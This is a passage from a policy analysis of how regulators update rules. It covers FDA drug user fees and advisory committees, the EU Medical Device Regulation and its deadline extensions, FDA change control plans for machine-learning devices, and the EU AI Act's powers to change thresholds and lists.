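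Even if confirmatory trials finished sooner, FDA would still have to decide what evidence is enough for regular approval. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs more than five years after accelerated approval. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them, but FDA had converted 29 to regular approval. Some conversions therefore relied on indirect measures, as the accelerated approvals had.

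GAO also found that FDA's records on safety issues and post-approval studies were too incomplete, late and inaccurate to show whether drugs with expedited approval carried more safety risks, according to Pink Sheet's *Do Drugs Given Expedited Approval Have More Safety Risks?* (2016). RAPS reported that FDA's drug centre had not formally tracked 144 potential safety issues it had identified.

### Fees, careers and committee seats

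Since 1992, drug companies have paid FDA fees to help fund its reviews, and FDA has agreed to review deadlines in return. The fees cover about two thirds of FDA's spending on human drugs. They provided most of the growth in the agency's total funding between 2008 and 2024, according to GAO's *FDA* (2026).

FDA negotiates the terms of its user fees with industry every five years, before Congress renews the law that authorizes them. Citeline's *Post-Marketing Regulation & Studies* reported that in the latest talks, industry questioned whether the fees should keep paying for Sentinel. Sentinel searches insurance claims and health records for side effects and, unlike a database of spontaneous reports, can show how many people took a drug. Companies can therefore use the fee talks to influence how well FDA monitors their products, without lobbying over any particular warning.

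Some evidence suggests that FDA's review deadlines affect drug safety. Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. They counted three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications, according to Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*. MDedge reported that these events were significantly more common among drugs approved close to the deadline and among those with accelerated approval. Downing and colleagues could not tell whether officials under time pressure approve drugs they would otherwise have examined further, or whether difficult applications take longer to review and carry more risk to begin with.

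Defenders of the fees reply that they sped up approvals without a proven loss of safety. GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was 3.1% in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% in the eight years after. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, with an extreme upper limit of 56,000 lost to drugs that companies later withdrew. Pharmacy Times reported that, in the study by Downing and colleagues, drugs that FDA reviewed in under 200 days had significantly fewer safety events. Speed alone therefore does not seem to be the problem, but rushing a difficult file to meet a deadline could still cause harm.

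Bien and Prasad (2016) traced 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood-disease drugs for FDA between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies. The prospect of such jobs may give reviewers a motive to please companies, but the study did not test whether those who left had been more lenient. Companies value people who know the rules and can prepare a sound application, so a strict reviewer may be just as employable.

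Researchers have more direct evidence on advisory committees, because members vote. Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed votes by about 1,400 members of FDA drug committees between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial tie was to the company under review voted in its favour about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members without ties. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. Lurie and colleagues (2006) found at least one conflict of interest in 73% of 221 meetings, but excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the majority verdict at any meeting. The committees only advise FDA, which can order a label change without their approval.

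### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the FDA commissioner announced that employees of regulated companies would no longer serve on advisory committees where the law allowed the agency to exclude them. This can change little for drug committees, because the U.S. Code's *New drugs* requires each panel to include a representative of consumers and a representative of manufacturers not directly affected by the matter.

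The health department proposed in March 2025 to cut about 3,500 FDA staff, and the effects were not yet known when GAO reviewed the agency in 2026. GAO had identified staffing problems before the reorganisation. Cutting staff who assess side effects could delay warnings without breaching section 505(o)(4), because no statutory deadline applies until FDA has decided that a label should change.

FDA replaced its main database of side-effect reports with a new system in March 2026. It has also been removing warnings that newer evidence does not support. Citeline reported that FDA asked Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly to delete a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from the labels of their GLP-1s, a newer group of obesity drugs. FDA had based the warning on older medicines, and a comprehensive review found no increased risk with GLP-1s.

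## European medical devices: standards, common specifications and repeated deadline extensions

The FDA and EMA examine a medicine before a company may sell it, but no public agency does the same for a pacemaker or a hip implant in the EU. The manufacturer has to show that the device complies with the law. For all but the lowest-risk products, a private firm called a notified body checks the evidence and issues a certificate. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fee. With the certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU.

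The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation or MDR, governs devices from sticking plasters to heart valves and sorts them into four risk classes. A companion regulation covers diagnostic tests on blood and other samples.

### Breast implants filled with industrial silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its files. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system since 1997 and inspected the factory regularly. But it announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. French officials uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, between 300,000 and 400,000 women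 worldwide had received PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that the old law did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits or test devices, but did require them to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

The Commission proposed the MDR in September 2012, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in April 2017. In September 2013, the Commission used its existing powers to tighten the supervision of notified bodies by implementing regulation and to recommend, without binding force, that they make unannounced visits. This partial remedy came almost eight years before the MDR applied. The MDR then made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years and required stronger clinical evidence, including for devices already on sale.

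### Four ways to change the requirements

Annex I of the MDR sets out what a device must achieve, mostly in general terms. For example, it requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible but does not set a maximum failure rate for heart valves. The detail comes from elsewhere and can change in four ways.

| Route | Example | Time taken | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "State of the art" clause | Manufacturers move to a new edition of the standard on risk management | No formal procedure; a certifier may not check for some years | Yes |
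| Harmonised standard | The Commission lists that edition | 29 months from international publication | No, but following it creates a presumption of compliance |
| Common specification | Rules for dermal fillers and other products without a medical purpose | Five years and eight months from the statute | Yes |
| Guidance | Criteria for "well-established" technologies | Three years from the statute | No |

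The "state of the art" clause is the most unusual of these because the legal duty becomes stricter as good practice improves, without any amendment. Annex I requires devices to be safe and effective "taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art". The MDR does not define the phrase, but standards writers use it to mean what science, technology and experience have established at a given time, which need not be the most advanced solution available. Insulin pump software that met the duty in 2017 may fail it today if attackers have since learned to break its encryption.

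A new edition of ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, appeared in December 2019, but the Commission did not list the European version until May 2022. Under guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a body of national officials, the latest edition of a standard generally reflects the state of the art whether or not the Commission has listed it. Manufacturers therefore had good reason to adopt the new edition more than two years before it gained any formal status.

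The clause's requirements can change without a proposal, committee vote or dossier, so the update lag could in principle be close to zero, but someone still has to notice that a device has fallen behind. Older devices are compared with current practice mainly when their certificates are renewed, and a certificate lasts up to five years. Notified bodies can also disagree about what current practice is, since nobody publishes when it changes. Because the duty depends on what people in the field generally acknowledge, a weakness that all manufacturers share may never count as a breach.

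The Commission must consult the Medical Device Coordination Group before adopting common specifications. Under the Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must follow these specifications unless they can justify a solution that is at least as safe and effective. This exception does not apply to makers of certain products without a medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses, dermal fillers and liposuction equipment.

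Legislators considered these products dangerous enough to bring under the MDR, but it would cover them only once common specifications applied. The statute required the Commission to adopt the specifications by May 2020, a deadline that legislators later moved to May 2021. The Commission adopted them in December 2022, and they applied from June 2023. Until then, the Commission's delay left customers who bought fillers sold purely for cosmetic use without the protection that legislators had voted for six years earlier.

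Guidance is quicker because the MDCG can agree on it without a formal procedure. In April 2020 the MDCG described when a technology counts as well established, using criteria such as a simple and stable design, a long history on the market and no known safety problems. The MDR relaxes some requirements for devices of this kind, such as sutures, dental braces and bone screws, but only for those it lists. The guidance could help manufacturers work out how much clinical evidence an older device needed, but it could not add devices to the lists, which the Commission could do by delegated act. In December 2025, more than five years after the guidance, the Commission proposed replacing the lists with a general definition based on it.

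### Why so few standards were ready

When the MDR began to apply on 26 May 2021, the Commission had not listed any harmonised standards under it. It listed the first five in July 2021 and another nine in January 2022. By October 2024 it had amended the list five times, according to nlfnorm.cz's *EU Regulations on Medical Devices*, a Czech web page on product rules.

The delay started with the Commission's request for standards, which needs consultation and a committee vote. The Commission issued its first request in May 2020, three years after the statute, and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC rejected it the following month. They accepted a second request in 2021. It covered more than 200 standards, most of them existing ones that needed revision, and set a deadline of May 2024, which the Commission later extended to May 2028.

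Drafting then takes years, partly because many device standards are international. Manufacturers want to use the same test in Europe, Japan and the United States, so European committees usually adopt the ISO or IEC text and add an annex that links each clause to a requirement in the MDR. If the text does not match the requirement, the committees must either amend a document that other countries already use or state that it covers only part of the law.

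Consultants working for the Commission then assess the draft before the Commission decides whether to list it. These checks became more important after 2016, when the Court of Justice held in the *James Elliott* case that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The Commission could no longer easily treat a listed standard as a private document that only engineers were responsible for. Standards for the AI Act were later delayed too.

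Even after listing a standard, the Commission may allow a long transition. RAPS's *Commission gives medtech companies 5 years to adapt to symbols standard* reported a five-year transition for a standard on the symbols used on labels and packaging. A long transition makes sense for labels because companies have to redesign and reprint them for thousands of products, with little benefit to patients. It would be much harder to defend for a test that detects leaking implants.

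Companies could still sell devices despite the shortage of listed standards. Many followed an unlisted standard and argued that it met the law. But they lost the presumption of compliance, so each notified body had to judge for itself whether the standard was good enough. This added work for notified bodies, which were already overloaded.

### Deadlines that only legislators could move

Manufacturers had to obtain a new certificate under the MDR for every existing device that needed a notified body, however long it had been on the market. Article 120 of the MDR set the date by which certificates under the old law would expire. When the MDR took effect, few notified bodies had permission to work under it, because they too had to pass a stricter assessment. Many manufacturers also applied late or sent incomplete files.

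In January 2023 the Commission proposed to extend the deadline and gave figures on certificates and applications. Notified bodies had counted 22,793 valid certificates under the old law in 2022, of which 17,095 were due to expire between January and May 2024. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the MDR, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. At that pace they would have issued about 7,000 by May 2024. New certificates do not always replace old ones one for one, but the gap was too large for that to matter. Hospitals could have lost access to thousands of devices with no known defect.

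In December 2022, the MDCG issued guidance suggesting that national authorities give manufacturers more time after a certificate expired by using a power meant for non-compliant but acceptably safe products. This could at best be a stopgap, because officials cannot change a statutory deadline by interpreting another article generously. Only Parliament and the Council could do that, and they amended the transition rules for devices or diagnostic tests four times in just over four years.

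| Law signed | Time since proposal | What it postponed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2020 | 3 weeks | The start of the MDR, from May 2020 to May 2021 |
| 25 January 2022 | 15 weeks | Deadlines for diagnostic tests |
| 15 March 2023 | 10 weeks | The deadline for existing devices, from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk |
| 13 June 2024 | 20 weeks | Deadlines for diagnostic tests again, to the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on risk |

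The official reason for the 2020 postponement was the pandemic, while the later laws responded mainly to a lack of certification capacity. All four laws passed in less time than the Commission took to list the new edition of ISO 14971. Legislators can evidently act within weeks when shortages threaten and hardly anyone opposes more time. But the extensions did not change the underlying rules, and the Commission itself later described them as a short-term solution. They also rewarded waiting, since manufacturers that had paid early for a new certificate bore an expense their competitors could postpone. The 2023 law partly addressed this by granting the extra time only to manufacturers that applied by May 2024 and signed a contract with a notified body by September 2024.

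For products without a medical purpose, the transition dates were in the Commission's implementing regulation, so the Commission could extend them itself. It did so on 20 June 2023, two days before that regulation applied. Legislators could have delegated the dates in Article 120 in the same way. The objections are that the date on which patients receive better protection is arguably a political choice that the treaty reserves for legislators, and that a Commission able to postpone it would face constant requests to do so. A power limited to extensions of a few months, and available only when certification capacity falls below a stated level, would have answered much of this.

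### The revision proposed in December 2025

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would rewrite much of the MDR. By then there were 51 notified bodies under the MDR. The Commission's evaluation found that the MDR had made devices safer, but at a high and often disproportionate cost, and that some innovative and niche devices had become harder to obtain. The Commission estimates that the changes would save more than €3 billion a year.

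Several provisions would make later updates easier:

- The Commission could set the level and structure of notified bodies' fees.
- Independent expert panels would review notified bodies' clinical assessments only for implants in the highest risk class, but the Commission could add other types of device by delegated act.
- A manufacturer and its notified body could agree on a predetermined change control plan, which lets the manufacturer carry out listed future changes without a new application.
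- In a public health emergency, the Commission could authorise devices on its own initiative.

The Commission's summary of the proposal includes no general power to move transition dates, so extending them to deal with another backlog would again require a new law. The Commission has also tried to speed up certification with its existing powers. On 12 December 2025, four days before the proposal, it published a draft implementing regulation on notified bodies' procedures, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026).

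Other changes would reduce the checks. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews instead. Manufacturers would update their safety reports less often. Notified bodies could inspect remotely, and only every two years where there were no safety concerns. Unannounced audits, which the EU introduced because of PIP, would take place only when there was a specific reason. Audits limited in this way would not have helped much against PIP, because its paperwork gave its certifier little reason for suspicion for more than a decade.

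Open-ended certificates would also weaken the "state of the art" clause, because an expiry date puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. In December 2018 Allergan's certificate for its textured breast implants lapsed because the French notified body GMED wanted more data before renewing it, and the implants left the European market without anyone having to prove that they were unsafe. If the certificate had had no end date, GMED would have needed grounds to suspend it. Supporters of the change reply that renewals repeat work already done in annual audits and take assessors away from new devices. The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) argues that open-ended certificates maintain high levels of patient safety while removing red tape.

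Industry sent most of the 427 valid submissions to the four-week consultation in autumn 2025, with 199 from companies and 61 from business associations. Non-governmental organisations sent 36, and a consumer organisation sent one. Many of the companies were small, and small firms find the MDR especially expensive. The European Commission decided against a full impact assessment, partly because of time constraints, and relied on its evaluation and a staff paper on the evidence and savings. It therefore avoided the stage at which its own scrutiny board had stopped the revision of REACH, but outsiders had less information to check the claim that lighter rules would not harm patients.

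In March 2026 Simmons & Simmons expected adoption by that summer. Parliament's public health committee adopted its position only shortly before 8 December, and kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Pharma Deutschland's *MDR-Reform* reported that health ministers agreed on the Council's position on 8 December and would keep recertification for high-risk devices. Germany, France and Denmark had wanted to abolish recertification completely, which would have saved an estimated €227 million a year. Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate a common text.

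### Who chooses the examiner

A notified body that refuses a certificate may lose a customer. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested how much this mattered by inventing a company and a hip implant whose design resembled that of a recalled implant. They found a notified body in Slovakia that was prepared to approve it. A certificate from any notified body allowed a device to be sold throughout the EU, so a manufacturer with a bad product needed only one to approve it. This case happened under the old law and does not prove that most notified bodies were lax.

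The MDR made it harder for notified bodies to attract customers by being lenient. National authorities must assess notified bodies together with experts from the Commission and other member states, and notified bodies must rotate their assessors and may not advise the companies they certify. The shortage of capacity probably helped too, since a notified body with a long queue has little reason to fear losing a customer. This effect will weaken as the queue shortens. If the Commission set the fees, notified bodies could compete less on price, but they could still attract business by being quick or undemanding.

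Industry influences standards in a different way, through manufacturers' employees who help to draft them and may favour tests that their own products pass. The main public safeguard is the Commission's power to review a standard and refuse to list it, so part of the delay in listing comes from this check. The "state of the art" clause partly bypasses the check, because a new edition of a standard can shape what notified bodies expect before the Commission has reviewed it.

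Defenders of both arrangements say that industry and the notified bodies have the expertise. An engineer who has spent years making catheters knows how a coating fails after sterilisation, and an assessor who sees files from many competitors can recognise a weak test. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* uses the same reasoning to argue that the specialised notified bodies should assess AI in medical devices. Manufacturers have an interest in keeping the certifiers they know, but the point about expertise is sound, and officials would write worse standards without help from industry and the notified bodies.

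That argument supports letting experts take part more strongly than it supports letting manufacturers choose their own examiners. The FDA also charges device companies fees and employs specialists, but a company cannot take its application to a competing agency. The EU could keep private certifiers and have a public authority assign them to manufacturers, although it would then need another way to make slow certifiers work faster.

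TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the association of German testing companies, warned on 8 December that the Council's position would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. The association's members earn money from those checks, and one TÜV company failed to detect PIP's fraud. The statement proposes fewer and cheaper checks only for manufacturers with a proven record of quality. That would focus scrutiny where it is most useful, provided the record comes from unannounced inspections.

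## United States medical devices: changes approved in advance

In the United States, FDA makes most of the decisions that Europe leaves to notified bodies. Most devices that need its permission go through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Under all three routes, FDA permits the version it has examined, so a manufacturer that makes a significant change normally has to apply again.

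That suits a hip implant, whose design may stay the same for years. Software changes much more often, and machine-learning software, which learns a task from examples, can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner or start treating older patients, so that its images no longer resemble the ones the software learned from. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, explain that the software, unlike radiologists, cannot adjust to such shifts. Retraining it on newer images would help, but getting the new version approved was so slow and expensive that obsolete systems stayed in use too long. They cite a finding that only 2% of AI devices authorised by the FDA were reported to have been updated with new data.

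Regulators therefore face what researchers call the update problem (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2023, *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*). Patients miss out on improvements if FDA authorises only the version it reviewed, but they may face risks that arose after its review if it lets the software keep learning. So far, caution has prevailed. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, reports that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 machine-learning devices by June 2026. These are generally locked, meaning that they do not learn from new data once on sale.

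### A plan in three parts

FDA proposed a compromise in April 2019, and Congress wrote it into law on 29 December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer's application can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes that would normally need a new application. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

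Under *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot win approval for a weak product by promising to fix it later. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. Competitors that use the device as a predicate must compare their products with the version FDA reviewed, not a version the manufacturer has since changed under its plan. Otherwise, they could compare their products with a device whose changes FDA had never examined individually.

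*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. FDA published the guidance in December 2024, five years and eight months after the first proposal, and reissued it in August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The 2025 version keeps the same three parts.

The first part describes the planned changes. FDA recommends that it list a limited number of specific changes that the company can test, such as retraining on more images or making the software work with another camera. The company should also state how often it expects to update the device, whether the software will install changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The changes must stay within the device's intended use.

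For each change, the modification protocol then sets out where new data will come from, how the company will retrain and test the model, what results an update must achieve, and how users will learn about it. The company must set the pass marks in advance and keep the test data away from the engineers who develop the model. If an update fails, the company must record the failure and not release the update, although it can repeat the test if the cause was unrelated to the plan.

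The last part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination, because two changes that are harmless on their own may be harmful together.

A company that departs from its plan will generally be selling an adulterated and misbranded device. FDA can seize the device or ask a court to stop its sale. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application.

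### Retraining an X-ray reader

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, so that radiologists can look at the most urgent images first. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain it to find more of the misplaced tubes. Two measures show how well it works:

sensitivity = misplaced tubes flagged ÷ all misplaced tubes

specificity = correctly placed tubes not flagged ÷ all correctly placed tubes

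The numbers below are invented. Suppose the locked test set contains 200 X-rays with misplaced tubes and 800 with correctly placed ones, and the plan sets a floor of 85% for both measures. The floor applies to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

| Version | Sensitivity (lower end) | Specificity (lower end) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 184 of 200 = 92% (87.4%) | 704 of 800 = 88% (85.6%) | FDA authorises it |
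| First retraining | 190 of 200 = 95% (91.0%) | 712 of 800 = 89% (86.6%) | The company may release it |
| Second retraining | 194 of 200 = 97% (93.6%) | 664 of 800 = 83% (80.2%) | The company may not release it |

The company can release the first retrained version once it has completed the steps in its protocol, including any label changes. The second retrained version finds even more misplaced tubes, but it raises 136 false alarms, compared with the original's 96, and fails the specificity test.

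Suppose the company uses the same X-rays to teach the software to detect collapsed lungs, and the software does this just as accurately. The company needs a new application because the plan does not mention collapsed lungs. Even a change that the plan does mention can need one if the company alters the test. In another of FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software for a group of patients named in its plan, but has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in the protocol. FDA would also require a new application for this change.

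### A real update, tested on the same 300 patients

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change control plan. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026), Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, who include Imvaria staff, compared the two versions on the 300 patients from the study that supported the original authorisation.

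The new version identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease and correctly classified 191 of the 217 without it, in each case three more than the first version. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the new version only had to exceed 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity and show that it was less than ten percentage points worse than the first on each measure.

With a margin like this, it matters which version the company compares an update with. If it compared each update only with the version before it, three updates that each lost four points could all pass, given a large enough test set, and the third would be 12 points worse than the original. FDA recommends testing each update against both the original and the most recent version, which would reveal the decline.

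### Few plans, and incomplete summaries

Most manufacturers have not used the new option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4%) had a plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%), more than half of them in radiology. Finding 28 plans in 2024 is compatible with finding 43 over the three years, so much of the gap between the percentages may come from which devices each study included.

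Dabek and colleagues called the low use of plans a possible "missed opportunity" and concluded that unidentified barriers remained. Companies with little experience of FDA seemed able to get plans authorised, so the procedure may not be the main obstacle. Some companies may not intend to retrain their software, so a plan would be wasted effort for them.

FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance an update must achieve, but companies can withhold trade secrets. Eglovitch reported that 90% of the 43 plans had a public list of changes, 83% a protocol, 74% an explanation of how users would be notified and 72% an impact assessment. 72% had all four. For the rest, a hospital considering the device could not learn from public documents everything FDA recommends a plan should cover.

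### Changes nobody planned

A plan can cover only changes that the company anticipates when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* notes that anticipating changes is often impossible for innovative AI devices. FDA gives an example in which a company retrains software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The new version turns out to predict instability before it starts. This could save lives, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the company must submit a new application before offering the device for that purpose. The difficulty would be greater for frontier models, whose developers may discover new abilities only after training.

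FDA explains the limit by saying that it would struggle to judge in advance whether a device would be safe for a new use. When a company applies again, the agency intends to focus on what has changed most. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans, repeated applications could create bottlenecks and delay improvements for patients. The limit on unforeseen changes seems justified, because a plan that allowed any improvement would leave FDA with almost nothing specific to review.

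Some in the industry wanted FDA to go further and exempt certain software from 510(k) review. FDA rejected a petition to do this for computer-aided detection devices and reaffirmed change control plans as its preferred way to handle updates, according to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*.

### Permission to update, but no duty

A company with a change control plan does not have to make the planned changes, and FDA does not count it as a deviation if the company never makes them. A device can therefore keep getting worse while the procedure for improving it goes unused. Unlike label orders for medicines, change control plans shorten the update lag mainly for changes that companies already want to make.

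Somebody also has to notice when a device's performance declines. *AEGIS* points out that FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because such a loss is not a reportable event. González and colleagues add that the rules do not define what counts as a deterioration in performance. Hatherley and Sparrow criticised FDA's original proposal for suggesting that manufacturers might monitor their own systems. In its later guidance, FDA asks companies how they will track problems and whether they can return to an earlier version. It can also require them to notify users if a device does not work as intended under its plan. But manufacturers still do most of the measuring, and they have a commercial interest in the results.

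The choice of measure can also hide a problem. In a simulation in *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026), a model remained equally good at ranking patients by risk for a year, while the average gap between its predicted risks and the true ones grew from 2 to 12 percentage points. A company that monitored only the ranking would have missed this growing error, which is why a plan needs more than one measure. The simulation does not show how often this happens in hospitals.

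Recalls suggest that testing before sale misses some errors. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which were associated with 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors.

Closer monitoring of every device would be expensive. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025) proposes focusing it on devices whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, and relying on existing safety procedures for the rest. This would make good use of limited staff if FDA could identify the unpredictable devices before they caused harm.

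### Different hospitals and ageing tests

If each hospital's copy of a device learns from local patients, the copies will diverge, and the same scan could produce different results in two cities. Hatherley and Sparrow argue that regulators would then have to monitor every copy, and that some patients might receive worse care than others. But software adapted to local patients may serve them better than identical copies would. Hospitals could train a shared model without pooling their records, although this needs equipment that many cannot afford.

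FDA allows local changes if the plan explains what justifies them, and it expects the label to describe the version in use at each site. Most devices are still locked, so copies that differ between sites are mainly a future problem. But identical copies can already perform differently because hospitals have different patients and scanners. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* therefore recommends making repeated local monitoring central to the oversight of these devices.

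The patients in the Fibresolve test set came from registries and trials that collected their data between 2005 and 2018, so the 2026 comparison could not show how either version performs on today's patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not carry out a new independent validation. They argue that comparing versions on a fixed set of well-documented cases is far more efficient than running a clinical study for every update. Testing both versions on the same patients also makes the comparison fairer.

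Repeated use makes a test set less reliable, even if the patients in it remain typical. Suppose a company tries 20 retrained versions that are no better than the original, and each has an independent 5% chance of appearing better by luck. The probability that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

FDA asks companies how they will prevent developers from learning too much about a test set through repeated use, and how they will add newer data or replace old data. A company could keep the original set for comparisons and add a fresh set each year. It would need to write this into the plan from the start, because changing the test later could require a new application.

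### Replacing an outdated test method

FDA can also update the tests by recognising a consensus standard, much as the Commission lists harmonised standards. A manufacturer can then declare that its device meets the standard instead of justifying its own test method. Anyone can ask FDA to recognise a standard, and section 514(c) of the statute requires the agency to answer within 60 days and give its reasons. The EU, by comparison, took more than two years after publication to list the new edition of ISO 14971.

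FDA has used this power for AI. It recognised AAMI CR34971:2022, a document on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, to give developers more clarity, according to *AI in imaging*.

FDA can also withdraw recognition from a standard. A note printed alongside the U.S. Code's *§ 360e. Premarket approval* directs the agency to consider how far foreign regulators and the device industry rely on a standard. This helps FDA adopt tests that already work elsewhere, but companies could also cite their reliance on an old test as a reason to keep it.

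Recognition can be quick partly because no one has to use the standard. FDA took much longer to update its binding rules on manufacturers' quality systems. In February 2024 it issued a rule that incorporates the 2016 edition of the international standard ISO 13485, and the rule took effect in February 2026, ten years after that edition came out. FDA would have to issue another rule to make a later edition binding.

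A newly recognised test does not automatically replace the one in a change control plan. If a company's protocol specifies the old method, the company will probably have to keep using it for updates under the plan until FDA authorises a revised version.

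## The EU AI Act: powers to update thresholds, lists and codes

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes much of its structure from EU product law, including notified bodies, harmonised standards and common specifications. For the most capable models, it adds a numerical threshold based on training compute, which the Commission can change by delegated act. It also relies on a code of practice that developers can decline to sign or later leave.

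### A draft from before ChatGPT

The Commission proposed the law in April 2021. Its draft classified AI systems mainly by purpose, so a tool for marking exams or screening job applicants would be high-risk, while a spam filter would face hardly any duties. The drafters expected the technology to change, so they put a list of AI techniques in an annex that the Commission could update by delegated act.

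OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its underlying model could write a poem, suggest a diagnosis or produce software, so it had no single purpose that would place it in a risk category. A longer list of techniques would not have solved this. National governments, which had already been discussing general-purpose systems, agreed a few provisions on them a week after the release but left most of the detail to a future implementing act. Parliament wanted more, and the final law gained a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

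Parliament and the Council happened to be still working on the draft, so they could add the new chapter without a second law. Even so, the duties on general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

### What can change without a new law

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Every provider must have a copyright policy, and most must document their models. Providers of models "with systemic risk", a category meant for frontier models, must also test them for severe dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the providers.

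| What can change | Article | Instrument | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compute threshold for systemic risk | 51(3) | Delegated act | Parliament or the Council, within three months; either can extend this by three more |
| The status of a single model | 52(4) | Commission decision | Nobody beforehand; the provider can go to court, or ask for a reassessment after six months |
| Criteria for designating single models (Annex XIII) | 52(4) | Delegated act | As for the threshold |
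| What providers must document (Annexes XI and XII) | 53(6) | Delegated act | As for the threshold |
| High-risk uses of AI (Annex III) | 7(1) and 7(3) | Delegated act | As for the threshold |
| Harmonised standards | 40 | Standard written at the Commission's request | The Commission, by not listing it |
| Common specifications | 41 | Implementing act | A committee of member states |
| The code of practice | 56 | Voluntary code | Each signatory, for itself |

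The delegated powers run for five years and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke them at any time.

The Commission needs little evidence to use its powers over general-purpose models. It does not need a dossier, a scientific committee opinion or a vote by member states. Under Article 51(3), it can change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Annex III is harder to extend. A new high-risk use must fall within one of the eight areas already listed, such as education or employment, and must be at least as risky as the uses listed there.

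The Commission cannot yet adopt common specifications for general-purpose models. It can do so only after it has requested a harmonised standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered an inadequate one. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026.

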